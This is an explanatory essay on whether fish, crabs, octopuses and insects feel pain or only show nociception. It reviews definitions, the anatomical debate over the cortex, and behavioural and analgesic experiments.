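# Telling nociception from felt pain in fish and invertebrates

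## What separates nociception from pain

Nociception is the detection and processing of events that damage the body or could damage it. Pain is an unpleasant conscious experience of the kind associated with such damage. Someone who touches a hot stove usually has both: receptors in the skin respond to the heat, the hand jerks back, and then it hurts. The two occur together so often in people that everyday speech rarely separates them. In other animals, only nociception can be observed directly. Trout, crabs, octopuses and fruit flies all react to injury, and biologists have traced many of the mechanisms behind those reactions. Whether any of these animals feels pain is a separate question, and it matters because people catch, farm and experiment on them in enormous numbers.

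Telling nociception from felt pain is part of a larger question about sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. Much of the research concerns fish, insects, decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish, prawns and their relatives) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses). These animals cannot describe what they feel, so researchers have to infer it from nervous systems and behaviour. They can easily draw the wrong conclusion if they use "pain" to mean both a reaction and a feeling.

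An appendix to Luke Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* clarifies the vocabulary of nociception and pain well, though he stresses that he is not a specialist. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to investigate which kinds of beings merit moral concern. He considered consciousness one of several criteria and examined only that one.

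### The definitions

A noxious stimulus is an event that damages or could damage the body. It can be chemical (a strong acid), mechanical (pinching) or thermal (excessive heat), and can come from inside or outside the body. A nociceptor is a sensory receptor that responds only to noxious stimuli, or responds to them more than to harmless ones. Nociception is the encoding and later processing of noxious stimuli, whether or not the animal feels anything.

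Muehlhauser adapted these definitions from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body in the field. He dropped "neural" from the definition of nociception and replaced "tissue-damaging" with "body-damaging", because he wanted terms that would also fit robots and computers. The IASP has kept its narrower wording, and UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* defines nociception as the "neural process of encoding noxious stimuli". That wording excludes bacteria, which have no neurons, but both versions cover trout and flies.

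Muehlhauser's changes to the definition of pain matter more. The association then defined pain as an experience, both sensory and emotional, that is unpleasant and is either linked to real or possible tissue damage "or described in terms of such damage". He cut the clause about description because a creature might be in pain and be unable to describe it. He also added experiences that feel like the ones bodily damage normally causes, so that the definition includes pain from a damaged nerve and pain in a dream.

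In 2020 the association revised its definition in the same direction. Critics had objected that the old clause about description did not fit infants or people with dementia, according to *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain*. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the new wording, which drops that clause and counts an experience as pain if it resembles one associated with tissue damage. According to the accompanying notes, activity in sensory neurons is not enough to infer pain, and an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or any other animal.

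Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the new wording requires a connection between pain and tissue damage but also lets that connection fail. They are concerned with people who say they are in pain when an observer can find no matching damage. An injured trout poses the opposite problem, because an observer can see the damage but can't be sure the fish feels pain.

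Muehlhauser also declined to adopt a longer definition from Lynne Sneddon, a biologist known for experiments on pain in fish. In 2009 Sneddon added the behavioural conditions that an animal in pain should quickly learn to avoid the stimulus and should show lasting changes in behaviour that protect it from further injury and help it heal. Muehlhauser objects that whether such behaviour indicates pain or only nociception is an empirical question. If the behaviour is part of the definition, its link to feeling is true by definition and no experiment can test it. The definition would also imply that an animal that hurt badly but learned slowly was not in pain, which seems wrong. Sneddon's conditions may still be good evidence of pain, but researchers would have to show this empirically.

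In its 2012 notes on terminology, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) recommends the word "nociception" wherever the presence of pain is ambiguous, and gives animals as an example. This is a rule about cautious wording, but readers can mistake it for a finding that animals feel nothing.

### Nociception and pain come apart in people

Surgeons sometimes operate on the carpal tunnel, in the wrist, while the patient is awake. An injection of local anaesthetic near the armpit blocks the nerve fibres that run from the hand and arm to the spinal cord, so the patient can watch the operation and feel nothing, even though the nociceptors in the hand are firing intensely. Muehlhauser takes this example from James Rose and colleagues, who are sceptical about pain in fish. Conversely, a stroke in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, can leave a patient in pain with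 no activity in the body's nociceptors to account for it.

These cases show that nociception and pain are different. The anaesthetic case is a poor model of an injured fish, though, because the block stops the signals from reaching the brain. A sceptic about fish pain has in mind an animal whose brain receives the signals and acts on them, but which feels nothing.

Muehlhauser offers a closer example from his own teens. He would sometimes twist an ankle while chasing a basketball and not notice until the play ended, perhaps five seconds later, when he suddenly felt the pain. He suspects that a video would have shown him favouring the ankle before he felt anything. If so, his nervous system was adjusting his movements to the injury before it hurt. Fish may always respond to injury this way, without ever feeling pain.

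This is weak evidence. It relies on one man's memory, and he is only guessing that a video would have shown him limping. Muehlhauser also allows that some part of his brain may have consciously experienced the injury without "him" having access to that experience. But the example describes a coherent possibility, and anyone who has found an unexplained bruise will recognise something like it.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, notice pain but report that it does not bother them. They are aware of something, but it is not pain in the full sense by the definition above, which requires unpleasantness. An animal could in principle also be conscious of an injury and not mind it, so evidence that it is aware of the injury would not quite settle whether it suffers. Muehlhauser doubts that fish are conscious of injuries without minding them. He guesses that if they are conscious at all,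 at least some of their nociception is unpleasant.

### How widespread nociception is

Nociception is close to universal, so finding it in an animal is not very informative about whether the animal feels pain. Fruit flies have nociceptors, and so do nematode worms, including one much-studied species with only 302 neurons. In Muehlhauser's broad usage, bacteria respond to noxious stimuli when they swim away from harmful chemicals. A personal computer also does so when a sensor detects that its processor is becoming dangerously hot and a fan switches on, though few people think the computer is in pain.

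What counts as noxious varies with the species. Heat becomes noxious to one species of trout at about 33 °C, or perhaps as low as 25 °C, and to chickens at about 49 °C. Pompeii worms, which live beside hydrothermal vents, regularly encounter temperatures above 80 °C. Most mammals have nociceptors that detect acid, but African naked mole-rats do not, so a mole-rat's lack of reaction to acid would not show whether it can feel pain.

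The receptors also differ within a single body. In humans, thin insulated nerve fibres (Aδ fibres) carry signals for the fast, sharply located pain felt first after an injury, and thinner uninsulated ones (C fibres) carry signals for the slower, more diffuse pain that follows. Some C fibres respond to cooling instead, and others appear to carry pleasant touch, so fibre type alone is not enough to identify a nociceptor.

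### Behaviour without experience

Muehlhauser argues that even behaviour more complicated than that of bacteria and cooling fans need not involve feeling. He quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of a man who froze in mid-conversation during an epileptic seizure, then drank from a cup of coffee, touched a vase, stood up and walked to the door, apparently unaware of any of it. Muehlhauser also describes Dee Fletcher (a pseudonym), who lost much of her sight to carbon monoxide poisoning. She did no better than chance when asked to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but she rotated it correctly when asked to post it through the slot. Her vision was guiding her hand with information she was not conscious of, or at least could not report.

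Cases like these and his knowledge of programming lead Muehlhauser to conclude that any intelligent behaviour people perform consciously could in principle occur without consciousness, a view he calls consciousness inessentialism. Programmers can nearly always write many different programs that turn the same inputs into the same outputs. If consciousness depends on the internal processing, some of those programs might be conscious and others not.

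His extreme case is a table that lists a response to every possible input. It would behave exactly like a person, but only by looking up entries. The table could never exist, because even twenty remarks of ten words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 850 words, would need about 7.6 × 10^585 entries.

The argument assumes that what goes on inside matters, so someone who thinks that having a mind consists only in behaving the right way will not accept it. Even if an unfeeling animal could do everything a trout does, that tells us very little about how likely such an animal is. Muehlhauser says it is unclear whether any system of reasonable size could match human behaviour without experience, and he finds it quite plausible that many animals do have experiences alongside their more sophisticated behaviour.

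### The Hero

Researchers who argue that fish feel pain often work from a list of indicators. Victoria Braithwaite, a biologist who made the case for fish in 2010, relied on several, among them nociceptors and the transmission of their signals to a brain. Muehlhauser tests how much such a list can bear by imagining a computer program that meets it. He starts from *MESH: Hero*, a puzzle game in which the player steers a character, the Hero, through a maze of tiles to an exit, and he adds features one at a time:

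1. The Hero finds its own route to the exit, by searching through possible sequences of moves as a chess program does.
2. It has information only about objects in its line of sight, so it must explore and build up a map.
3. Objects move smoothly instead of jumping from tile to tile, and the Hero gets a "skin" ten pixels deep that registers collisions.
4. One in every hundred skin pixels becomes a nociceptor. When something touches one, a reflex moves the Hero away from the contact.
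5. The Hero gets a health meter that starts at 1,000. A collision in the skin costs 1 point, a collision deeper in the body costs 5, and at zero the Hero dies.
6. The Hero gets a "brain", a block of 50 by 50 pixels in its head. A nociceptor that registers a collision now sends a signal travelling towards the brain. When the signal arrives, the brain works out which side the contact was on and triggers the reflex.

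The finished Hero has nociceptors that send signals to a central processor. It has something like a mental representation of its surroundings, and its health meter and plans for avoiding death amount to a crude model of itself. It therefore appears to meet several of Braithwaite's indicators. Muehlhauser does not think the Hero is conscious, and he guesses that Braithwaite would agree. He believes the right kind of program would be conscious, so he does not rule the Hero out for being software.

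The terms "nociceptor", "representation" and "self-model" are loose enough to fit a program that any competent programmer could write. Whatever makes these features impressive in a fish must therefore be something not captured by the terms, and anyone who relies on a list of such features needs to explain what that is.

The example is a weak argument against pain in fish, and Muehlhauser does not offer it as one. He concedes in a footnote that it "isn't really a rebuttal" of Braithwaite, whose account includes details that the program does not match. His judgment that the Hero feels nothing also rests on intuition rather than measurement. He says this intuition weakens when he imagines a program too complicated for him to trace, or one whose workings begin to resemble his own experience. A trout's brain is currently too complicated for anyone to trace.

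Muehlhauser built the Hero with Braithwaite's list in view, whereas the trout's nociceptors and brain come from an ancestry it shares with humans, who do feel pain. The same feature could therefore be fair evidence of pain in a trout but worthless in a program.

### What would count as evidence

An observation favours pain only so far as it is more likely in an animal that feels pain than in one with nociception alone. In the notation of probability, for an observation E:

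$$\frac{P(\text{pain} \mid E)}{P(\text{nociception only} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{pain})}{P(E \mid \text{nociception only})} \times \frac{P(\text{pain})}{P(\text{nociception only})}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the observation, and the one before it is the strength of the evidence. An animal is about equally likely to pull away from heat whether or not it feels pain, so the evidence fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. If some other behaviour occurred in 80% of animals that felt pain and 20% of those that did not (invented numbers), seeing it would multiply the odds by four. Consciousness inessentialism means that the 20% can never be zero, though it can be small.

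Researchers have proposed several behaviours as possible evidence of felt pain. An animal's reactions may fade under an analgesic, a drug such as morphine that reduces pain in humans. The animal may guard, rub or groom the injured part (wound-directed behaviour). It may learn to stay away from a place where something noxious happened to it (conditioned place avoidance), or tolerate a noxious stimulus for food or shelter, but only up to a point (a motivational trade-off). Each of these behaviours, like any feature of the nervous system, is stronger evidence of pain the more surprising it would be in an animal that had nociception but felt nothing.

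## Examining the nervous system: the dispute over fish

### Nociceptors in trout

Bony fish have nociceptors, and hardly anyone in the dispute still contests this. The best-known evidence is an experiment on rainbow trout that Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle published in 2003 as *Do fishes have nociceptors?* They anaesthetised the fish and recorded from single nerve cells serving the face while they pressed on the skin, heated it and applied dilute acid. Of the 58 receptors, 22 responded to both pressure and damaging heat and so qualified as nociceptors. Eighteen of these also responded to the acid.

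Later recordings gave similar results. Ashley, Sneddon and McCrohan (2007), in *Nociception in fish*, tested 121 receptors in 39 trout and classed 39 of the receptors as nociceptors. Seventeen of these responded to pressure, heat and chemicals, and took stronger pressure to trigger than ordinary touch receptors.

Researchers have also recorded responses to noxious stimuli in the spinal cord, cerebellum, midbrain and forebrain of fish. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014), Brian Key, a biologist at the University of Queensland, does not dispute these recordings but denies that they are evidence of feeling.

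Finding nociceptors in trout does not establish that trout feel pain. Without nociceptors, an injury would have no ordinary way to hurt a trout, so finding none would have been strong evidence against pain. Finding them only removes that objection. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, call nociceptors "merely necessary, not sufficient" for pain.

James Rose, the sceptic who gave the carpal-tunnel example, argued that the 2003 experiment gave no legitimate evidence of pain in trout. In 2014 Rose and colleagues added that bony fish have mostly Aδ fibres, which they thought more likely to serve escape than pain. But in people Aδ fibres carry the first, sharp pain and C fibres carry the slower pain that follows, so a shortage of C fibres would at most suggest that fish don't feel the slower pain.

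### The argument from anatomy

Rose's main argument concerns the brain. He held that people are aware of what they sense only because of the cortex, the folded, layered outer part of the mammalian forebrain. Fish have no cortex, so he concluded that they cannot feel pain or fear. Key developed this into a more detailed argument in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), which runs roughly as follows:

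1. The structure of a neural circuit determines what the circuit can do.
2. Human pain depends on particular structures and circuits in the cortex.
3. Fish lack these structures and circuits, and lack any equivalent.
4. Therefore, fish do not feel pain.

Key's 2014 paper lists the relevant features of the cortex. The cortex has separate areas for different functions, and some of these areas contain maps of the body, in which neighbouring neurons receive signals from neighbouring patches of skin. Its layers separate incoming signals from outgoing ones. Tiny columns of 80 to 100 neurons run across the layers and sharpen the signal. Long-range connections carry activity back and forth between areas.

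Key thinks the returning signals are especially important. When experimenters use magnetic pulses to disturb signals returning to the first visual area of the cortex, people can lose awareness of what they were shown. He infers that feeling a burn or a pinprick likewise requires areas that exchange signals in loops. He requires all of these features "or their functionally analogous counterparts", so he does not insist on a cortex.

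### Whether another structure could do the same job

Many of Key's critics think evolution could have produced more than one mechanism for pain. Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, compares pain with vision. Some vertebrates and some invertebrates see well, though their eyes and nervous systems are completely different. Another critic points out that aeroplanes can fly with jet engines instead of propellers.

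In *Going beyond just-so stories* (2016), Key replied that such analogies don't explain how a fish's brain would produce pain. Engineers can explain why a propeller and a jet both work because they know how each produces thrust. Key argued that critics who locate fish pain in the brainstem or midbrain treat these regions as "black boxes", without saying which circuits there produce it or how.

The demand is fair, but Key cannot meet it either, because nobody knows how layers, maps and loops of activity produce a feeling. An engineer who knows what generates lift can recognise a wing on an unfamiliar animal. Without a comparable theory of pain, it is hard to tell which features of the human cortex are essential to pain and which are incidental features of mammals.

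The philosopher Robert Jones objected that Key moves from "people need this structure to feel pain" to "nothing without this structure feels pain", and the second claim does not follow from the first. Key replied that critics had misread him as requiring a human cortex, when he requires only certain features, which birds appear to share. This reply answers the cruder version of the objection but not Jones's, because Key drew the list of features from human and other mammalian brains and still needs a reason to extend it to all vertebrates.

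### Whether human pain needs the cortex

Key's premise about people is in dispute. In his 2017 report, Muehlhauser examined the wider claim that consciousness of any kind requires a cortex, and found two main types of argument for it. The first is that people seem to be aware of what some cortical regions process but not of what happens elsewhere in the brain. The second is that consciousness seems to disappear when certain cortical operations fail and to return when they recover. Patients in a persistent vegetative state, for example, show greatly reduced activity in parts of the cortex.

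Muehlhauser looked closely at only one body of evidence, on vision. The leading theory divides visual processing into a stream that identifies objects, usually consciously, and another that guides movement without awareness. The second stream let Dee Fletcher post a card through a slot whose angle she could not report. Both streams run through the cortex, so at best the theory shows that some cortical regions matter for conscious vision and others do not. Muehlhauser thought that several such bodies of evidence together might make a suggestive case, but he did not have time to check whether they agreed.

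Evidence on the other side comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces almost all of the cerebral hemispheres. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker described such children in 2007 as awake and often alert. They smile and laugh, cry and arch their backs, and prefer particular toys, tunes and people. Some learn to kick hanging trinkets to make a noise. In a later survey of 108 main caregivers of children with the condition, 94% thought their child could feel pain, and 88% said the child took turns with them in play.

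Muehlhauser gives three reasons for caution. The children cannot say what they feel. Small parts of the cortex usually survive and might be enough for experience. And when a brain develops without most of its cortex, other regions may come to produce experience even if they don't do so in a normal brain. The survey has another weakness as evidence about pain, because the caregivers inferred feelings from behaviour, as an observer of a trout would.

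Adults with brain damage pose a similar problem for Key. The University of Texas at Arlington (2021) described a patient called Roger, who had lost cortical regions often associated with pain but was more sensitive to pain than average. After reviewing his case and others, researchers there concluded that no single cortical region seems necessary for the unpleasantness of pain. Roger still had other parts of his cortex, so his case is stronger evidence against theories that locate pain in one region than against the claim that pain requires some cortex.

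In his reply to Key, Adam Shriver pointed out that a cortical region can play a direct part in pain at a particular time even if it is possible to feel pain without that region. Antonio and Hanna Damasio likewise argued that human feelings do not depend exclusively on the cortex.

Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, go further. They accept that the cortex is essential for complex perception, such as identifying an object, but think pain is an exception. In their view, pain signals only the need to fight or flee, and this information is available as soon as the incoming nerve passes its signal on. They propose that conscious pain arose in older parts of the brain and that the cortex began feeding information into it much later. If so, fish could feel pain without a cortex. However, this is an evolutionary hypothesis offered in a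 short commentary.

Experiments on rats with surgically disconnected forebrains don't settle the dispute. These rats still lick and shake a paw injected with an irritant, but morphine no longer reduces the behaviour. Key infers that rats feel pain in the forebrain. If pain does depend on the forebrain, licking a paw is poor evidence of it. Someone who thinks the brainstem can produce pain could reply that these rats are still hurting and that morphine fails because the surgery disconnected the region where it acts.

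Mike, a chicken in Colorado, lived for 18 months after an axe removed most of his head but left most of the brainstem. He strutted about and tried to preen. Muehlhauser notes that people who think consciousness requires a cortex can take Mike as proof of how much behaviour needs no experience, while their opponents can take him as evidence that a brainstem is enough for consciousness.

Muehlhauser concluded that the case that consciousness requires a cortex is "unconvincing", but he did not find the arguments against this requirement even moderately conclusive. He added that even proof that people need a cortex to be conscious would not settle the question for fish, because functions essential to consciousness might have moved into the cortex after mammals evolved one.

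### Whether fish lack an equivalent

Birds are the test case for Key's claim that fish have no equivalent. A bird's pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, lacks the cortex's layers. Key still accepts that birds appear to have the necessary machinery, because distinct regions of the pallium act like layers and column-like units run across them. More recent anatomy supports him on this. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, describes repeated column-like circuits in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls, but cautions that they do not directly establish feeling.

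Key had explicitly allowed for consciousness in birds, so Mason and Lavery are unfair to him when they write that the early anatomical arguments, including his, rule it out. Sneddon and Leach object more convincingly that if Key can accept that birds may be conscious, even though their brains are built quite differently from human ones, he needs a good reason to deny that fish are. They also accuse him of accepting certain kinds of data as evidence of pain in mammals and discounting the same kinds in fish.

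Key has reasons for treating fish differently. According to his 2014 paper, the fish pallium has five broad regions and no layers, visual signals spread diffusely across its upper part instead of forming maps, and nobody has found column-like circuits there. The midbrain and hindbrain of some fish do have layers and column-like modules, but he argues they lack the long-range loops.

Key also cites experiments in which the forebrain was removed. Rats without a forebrain fail to learn to avoid an electric shock. Goldfish without one still escape from a shock, and many fish in such experiments still learn to avoid it, although more slowly. Key therefore treats avoidance in fish as a reflex and avoidance in rats as consistent with pain. The comparison does show that a fish fleeing a shock is weak evidence of pain in its forebrain. But if fish feel pain in the midbrain, removing the forebrain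 would leave that pain intact, so Key's reading works only if one already accepts that the midbrain cannot produce pain.

The anatomical evidence is also incomplete. Key acknowledges that he is extrapolating from a few species to a group of about 30,000, and an undiscovered circuit may still exist. *Fish welfare in a changing world*, a recent review, reports that emotional states in fish involve structures homologous to the mammalian cortex (descended from the same ancestral structure). Shared ancestry alone does not refute Key's argument, because he accepts that part of the fish pallium is probably homologous to the cortex but claims that it lacks the right internal wiring.

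Mason and Lavery argue more generally that even if scientists knew a brain with some property was conscious, they would not know what to conclude about a brain with 95% of that property, or 80%. Most of the features on Key's list come in degrees. Maps can be sharp or blurred, and long-range connections dense or sparse. Key gives no threshold below which pain disappears, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a theory of how these features produce pain.

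### Counting the replies

The journal *Animal Sentience* published Key's 2016 article with a long series of commentaries. The biologist Culum Brown reported in *Fish pain: An inconvenient truth* (2016) that only three of the 34 commentaries then published, those by Rose, Paul Hart and Ben Diggles, supported Key. He concluded that most commentators broadly agreed that fish most likely feel pain. Mason and Lavery later found that 83% of 43 responses took no firm stance on whether fish can feel pain.

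These counts measure different things. Brown's count of Key's supporters does not distinguish commentators who believe fish feel pain from those who reject Key's argument but are unsure whether fish feel pain. By Mason and Lavery's figure, only about seven responses took a firm view either way, which does not fit well with the consensus Brown described. Neither count is a survey of the field, since the journal invited many of the commentaries and some people wrote more than one. Key replied that popular opinion does not decide scientific questions, and that the best way to prove him wrong would be to find the neural mechanism that generates pain.

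Stuart Derbyshire is not among Brown's three supporters, although his commentary is titled *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain* (2016). He concedes that circuits outside the cortex might give a fish an immediate, raw kind of "pain". He thinks a cortex is obviously necessary only if pain means explicitly knowing that one is in pain. The definition used here requires only an unpleasant experience, so the raw kind would count.

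### From anatomy to algorithm

Key has since moved away from lists of anatomical features. With the philosopher Deborah Brown, he proposed in *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) that researchers should first work out what computation a brain must perform to feel pain, and then ask which nervous systems could perform it. Their candidate has three levels:

1. A sensory pathway processes the noxious stimulus and produces an output, such as a movement.
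2. An internal model receives the same input and predicts that output. The brain compares the prediction with the actual output and uses the error to improve the model.
3. Another internal model combines the input with information from other senses and predicts what the model below it will produce. Its predictions feed back to make the lower model faster and more accurate.

Key and Brown compare this to a power station in which a computer predicts the output from the coal going in, while human operators oversee the computer using information it doesn't have. A brain organised this way has some implicit knowledge of its own processing, which they regard as a rudimentary form of awareness. They say this is necessary for pain but not sufficient, so meeting the condition would not by itself make a machine feel anything.

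Key and Brown argue that networks in the human cortex could run this algorithm but an octopus brain could not. They rely partly on older experiments in which researchers used electric shocks to train octopuses to reject an object by touch. After surgeons removed a group of lobes called the inferior frontal system, the animals no longer learned to let go. When shocked, they swam away still clutching the object. Key and Brown conclude that pain does not drive this kind of learning, since these animals reacted strongly to the shock but learned nothing from it.

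The experiment separates reacting from learning, but it does not show that an intact octopus feels nothing. The surgery may have removed the animal's ability to connect the object with a shock that still hurt. Key and Brown themselves compare the wiring of these lobes to that of the human hippocampus, which helps people learn from pain but, on their account, does not produce the feeling.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, applied the approach to insects and made explicit the change of emphasis from the cortex itself to the computation needed for subjective experience. They use the cortex as a source of clues about that computation and do not claim that every conscious animal needs one. In *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience* (2022), they postulated that any animal without the neural architecture for this kind of layered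 prediction cannot have subjective experience.

This is a better proposal than the anatomical list because it allows very different brains to qualify. Mason and Lavery think it sensible, if it can avoid the problem they raised about brains that have most of a required property. They also note that researchers can currently derive such an algorithm only from humans, and that experts disagree about what consciousness requires even in humans. Key and his colleagues still have to show that feeling pain requires a brain to predict its own processing. If a raw, unpleasant sensation can occur without this self-monitoring, as Derbyshire's concession allows, a fish could fail their test and still be in pain.

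## Choosing behavioural tests that an unfelt response would fail

### Responses that need no feeling

A behavioural test separates pain from nociception only if an animal that felt nothing would probably fail it. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery first exclude tests that don't meet this standard. They collected experiments on four kinds of subject they presume to be unconscious of the stimulus: plants and single-celled organisms; spinal cords cut off from the brain; mammals and birds without a cerebrum (the upper part of the brain, including the cortex); and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or otherwise unaware of the stimulus. If any of these subjects makes a response, the same response in a fish is weak evidence of pain.

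This excludes much of the behaviour that researchers have cited as evidence of pain in fish:

| Response | Subjects that show it |
|---|---|
| Pulling away from a noxious stimulus | People, cats and rats with severed spinal cords |
| Licking or biting the injured spot | Rats without a cerebrum |
| Reacting less under a drug | Rats with severed spinal cords, given morphine; mimosa leaves sprayed with the local anaesthetic lidocaine |
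| Learning that a signal goes with a shock (Pavlovian learning) | The single-celled *Paramecium*; sleeping people |
| Adjusting an existing reflex to avoid a shock (simple instrumental learning) | Rats with severed spinal cords |

Rats with severed spinal cords learned to keep a hind leg pulled up to avoid shocks to the foot, although no signal from the leg could reach the brain. After learning with one leg, they learned faster with the other.

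Rats without a cerebrum also cry out, try to escape and attack in response to a noxious stimulus. But once it stops, they go back to grooming or sitting still. They don't keep licking the injury or avoid the experimenter. An animal's behaviour after the stimulus ends may therefore be more informative than its immediate reaction.

In using this method, Mason and Lavery assume that consciousness requires a nervous system, that an animal with a brain needs the brain to be conscious, and that mammals and birds need their cerebrum. They also trust people's reports of being unaware, although someone might feel a stimulus and then forget it. Finally, they assume that what a person can do while temporarily unaware shows what an animal that was never conscious could do. They acknowledge that all of these assumptions can be challenged.

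The assumption about the cerebrum is the most contentious. If Baron and colleagues are right that older parts of the brain can produce pain, a rat without a cerebrum may be hurting while it licks its paw, and the method may be wrong to discard wound-licking as evidence. The exclusions based on plants and severed spinal cords don't have this problem.

### What Mason and Lavery would test instead

Mason and Lavery propose four kinds of test that their unconscious subjects have either failed or never convincingly passed.

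- **Working memory.** Some people with damage to the visual cortex can reach around an obstacle that they report they cannot see. They fail if they have to wait two seconds after the obstacle has gone from view. Using information after a delay may therefore require awareness.
- **Learning an arbitrary action.** An animal learns to do something outside its natural repertoire to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. Rats without a cerebrum failed to learn to climb onto a platform to get out of water.
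- **Reporting an internal state.** Experimenters train an animal to press one lever when it is in a particular state and another lever when it is not. Rats trained in this way to signal an alcohol hangover pressed the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal too, and after an eight-hour shift in their day.
- **Self-recognition and memory of past events.** Cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, pass a test of recognising themselves in a mirror. This is evidence that they are aware of what they see and of their own movements, but not that they feel pain. Mason and Lavery suggest marking a fish with one shape that irritates the skin and another that doesn't. Experimenters would later put each mark on the fish harmlessly and see whether it reacts differently to the one that used to hurt.

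Fish have already done something close to the second kind. Goldfish learned to jump over a hurdle to change a set of lights that predicted whether a shock was coming. Mason and Lavery would count this as good evidence of pain if experiments on people showed that such learning requires conscious awareness of the punishment. So far the human evidence is mixed. In one experiment, volunteers were told to keep the heat on one hand steady, while changes in the heat secretly rewarded a different behaviour. They learned that behaviour whether or not they could report the changes.

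Most experiments on fish and invertebrates use none of these tests. They can still exclude particular unfelt explanations.

### Trout with acid in their lips

Alongside their recordings of trout nociceptors, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle ran a behavioural experiment on 20 trout. They trained the fish to come for food when a light went on, then injected acetic acid, bee venom or salt water into the lips of some and only handled the rest. Elwood describes the results in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (2021). All the fish breathed faster and stopped feeding, but the effects lasted longer after acid or venom. Fish given either one took about three hours to feed again, while the others took little more than one hour. They also rocked from side to side on the gravel, and those given acid rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank. Swimming and use of a shelter stayed normal.

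*Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* reports that an analgesic reduced the trout's rocking and rubbing. The trout's behaviour changed for hours, which is more than a quick withdrawal reflex. But rats without a cerebrum also attend to their wounds, and morphine weakens reflexes even when the spinal cord is severed from the brain, so neither the rubbing nor the drug's effect is strong evidence that the trout felt anything.

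In a better-designed second experiment, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (*Novel Object Test*, 2003) put an unfamiliar object into the tank, which would normally frighten a trout. Trout with acid in their lips did not show the usual fear response unless they were also given morphine. A reflex confined to the lip can't explain this, because the acid changed how the fish responded to something it saw. Sedation probably doesn't explain the effect of morphine either, because the drug restored a response instead of suppressing one. But noxious signals might still crowd out other signals in a trout's brain without the trout feeling pain.

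A later study did not reproduce the feeding result. When Newby and Stevens injected trout with 2% and 5% acetic acid in 2008, the fish swam normally and were no slower to resume feeding. Sneddon objected that they had used a different protocol, and Stevens and Newby (2009) responded in *The Effects of the Acetic Acid 'pain' Test*. The different protocol means that this was not an exact replication, but if the effect disappears when the procedure changes, it is weak evidence about trout in general.

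Rose and colleagues (2014) argued more broadly that the measures used in such studies do not distinguish pain from nociception and that many of the results could not be replicated. They also cited many studies in which fish fed and moved normally immediately or soon after surgery. This is evidence against severe, lasting pain from surgery, but weaker evidence against brief or milder pain, which might not stop a fish from eating.

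### Crabs that weigh a shock against something else

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some species' shells to others. In 2009 Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. It took a higher voltage to drive a crab out of a preferred shell than out of a less preferred one (recounted in Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022, *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*). Shocked crabs that stayed in their shells were also quicker to move into a new one when offered it.

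A fixed reflex would produce the same reaction to the same shock in either shell, so the experiment rules out a fixed reflex. But a reaction can change with circumstances and still be unfelt. Rats without a cerebrum drink more sugar solution when hungry, and even nematode worms choose between conflicting stimuli. The two kinds of shell may also differ physically, for instance in how firmly a crab can hold on.

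Shore crabs normally move from light into the dark. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) put shore crabs in a lit area with a dark shelter and shocked some of them inside the shelter. On later trials, the shocked crabs were less likely to enter it, especially if the shock had been strong and the light was dim. The crab has to decide before any new shock arrives, so it must be using what it learned earlier. This rules out a reflex triggered by the shock itself, but not a learned aversion that the crab doesn't feel.

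### Drugs that reduce pain in humans

Analgesics can be used to test for pain because they should reduce behaviour that pain causes, but experiments on decapods show that the results are hard to interpret. Morphine reduced the reaction of one species of crab to electric shocks, and researchers took this as a sign of pain relief. But morphine also made these crabs less likely to flee from something they saw, so it may simply have made them less responsive.

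*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment that Barr and Elwood designed so that pain relief would make crabs enter a shelter more often. Shore crabs could escape bright light by entering the shelter, but some received shocks there. If morphine dulled the pain of the shocks, treated crabs should have kept using the shelter. The experiment produced no evidence that morphine relieved pain.

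Barr and Elwood (2024) got another negative result in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*. Crabs injected with acid in one leg rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some shed it. Morphine changed other behaviour but did not reduce these responses.

This does not show that crabs feel no pain, because morphine may not work as an analgesic in crabs. The problem is worse in insects, which lack genes for opioid receptors. A positive result would not have been conclusive either, since morphine weakens some responses even in rats with severed spinal cords. A morphine test in these animals is therefore very weak evidence either way.

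*Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus* (2026) reports that lidocaine and aspirin reduced the vigorous tail flips of Norway lobsters during electric shocks. But aspirin had side effects, including extra grooming, and lidocaine may sedate lobsters at high doses. Lidocaine also blocks nerve signals near where it is applied, so it would reduce the response to a shock whether or not the lobster felt pain. The experiment can help laboratories treat lobsters more humanely, but it can't distinguish nociception from felt pain.

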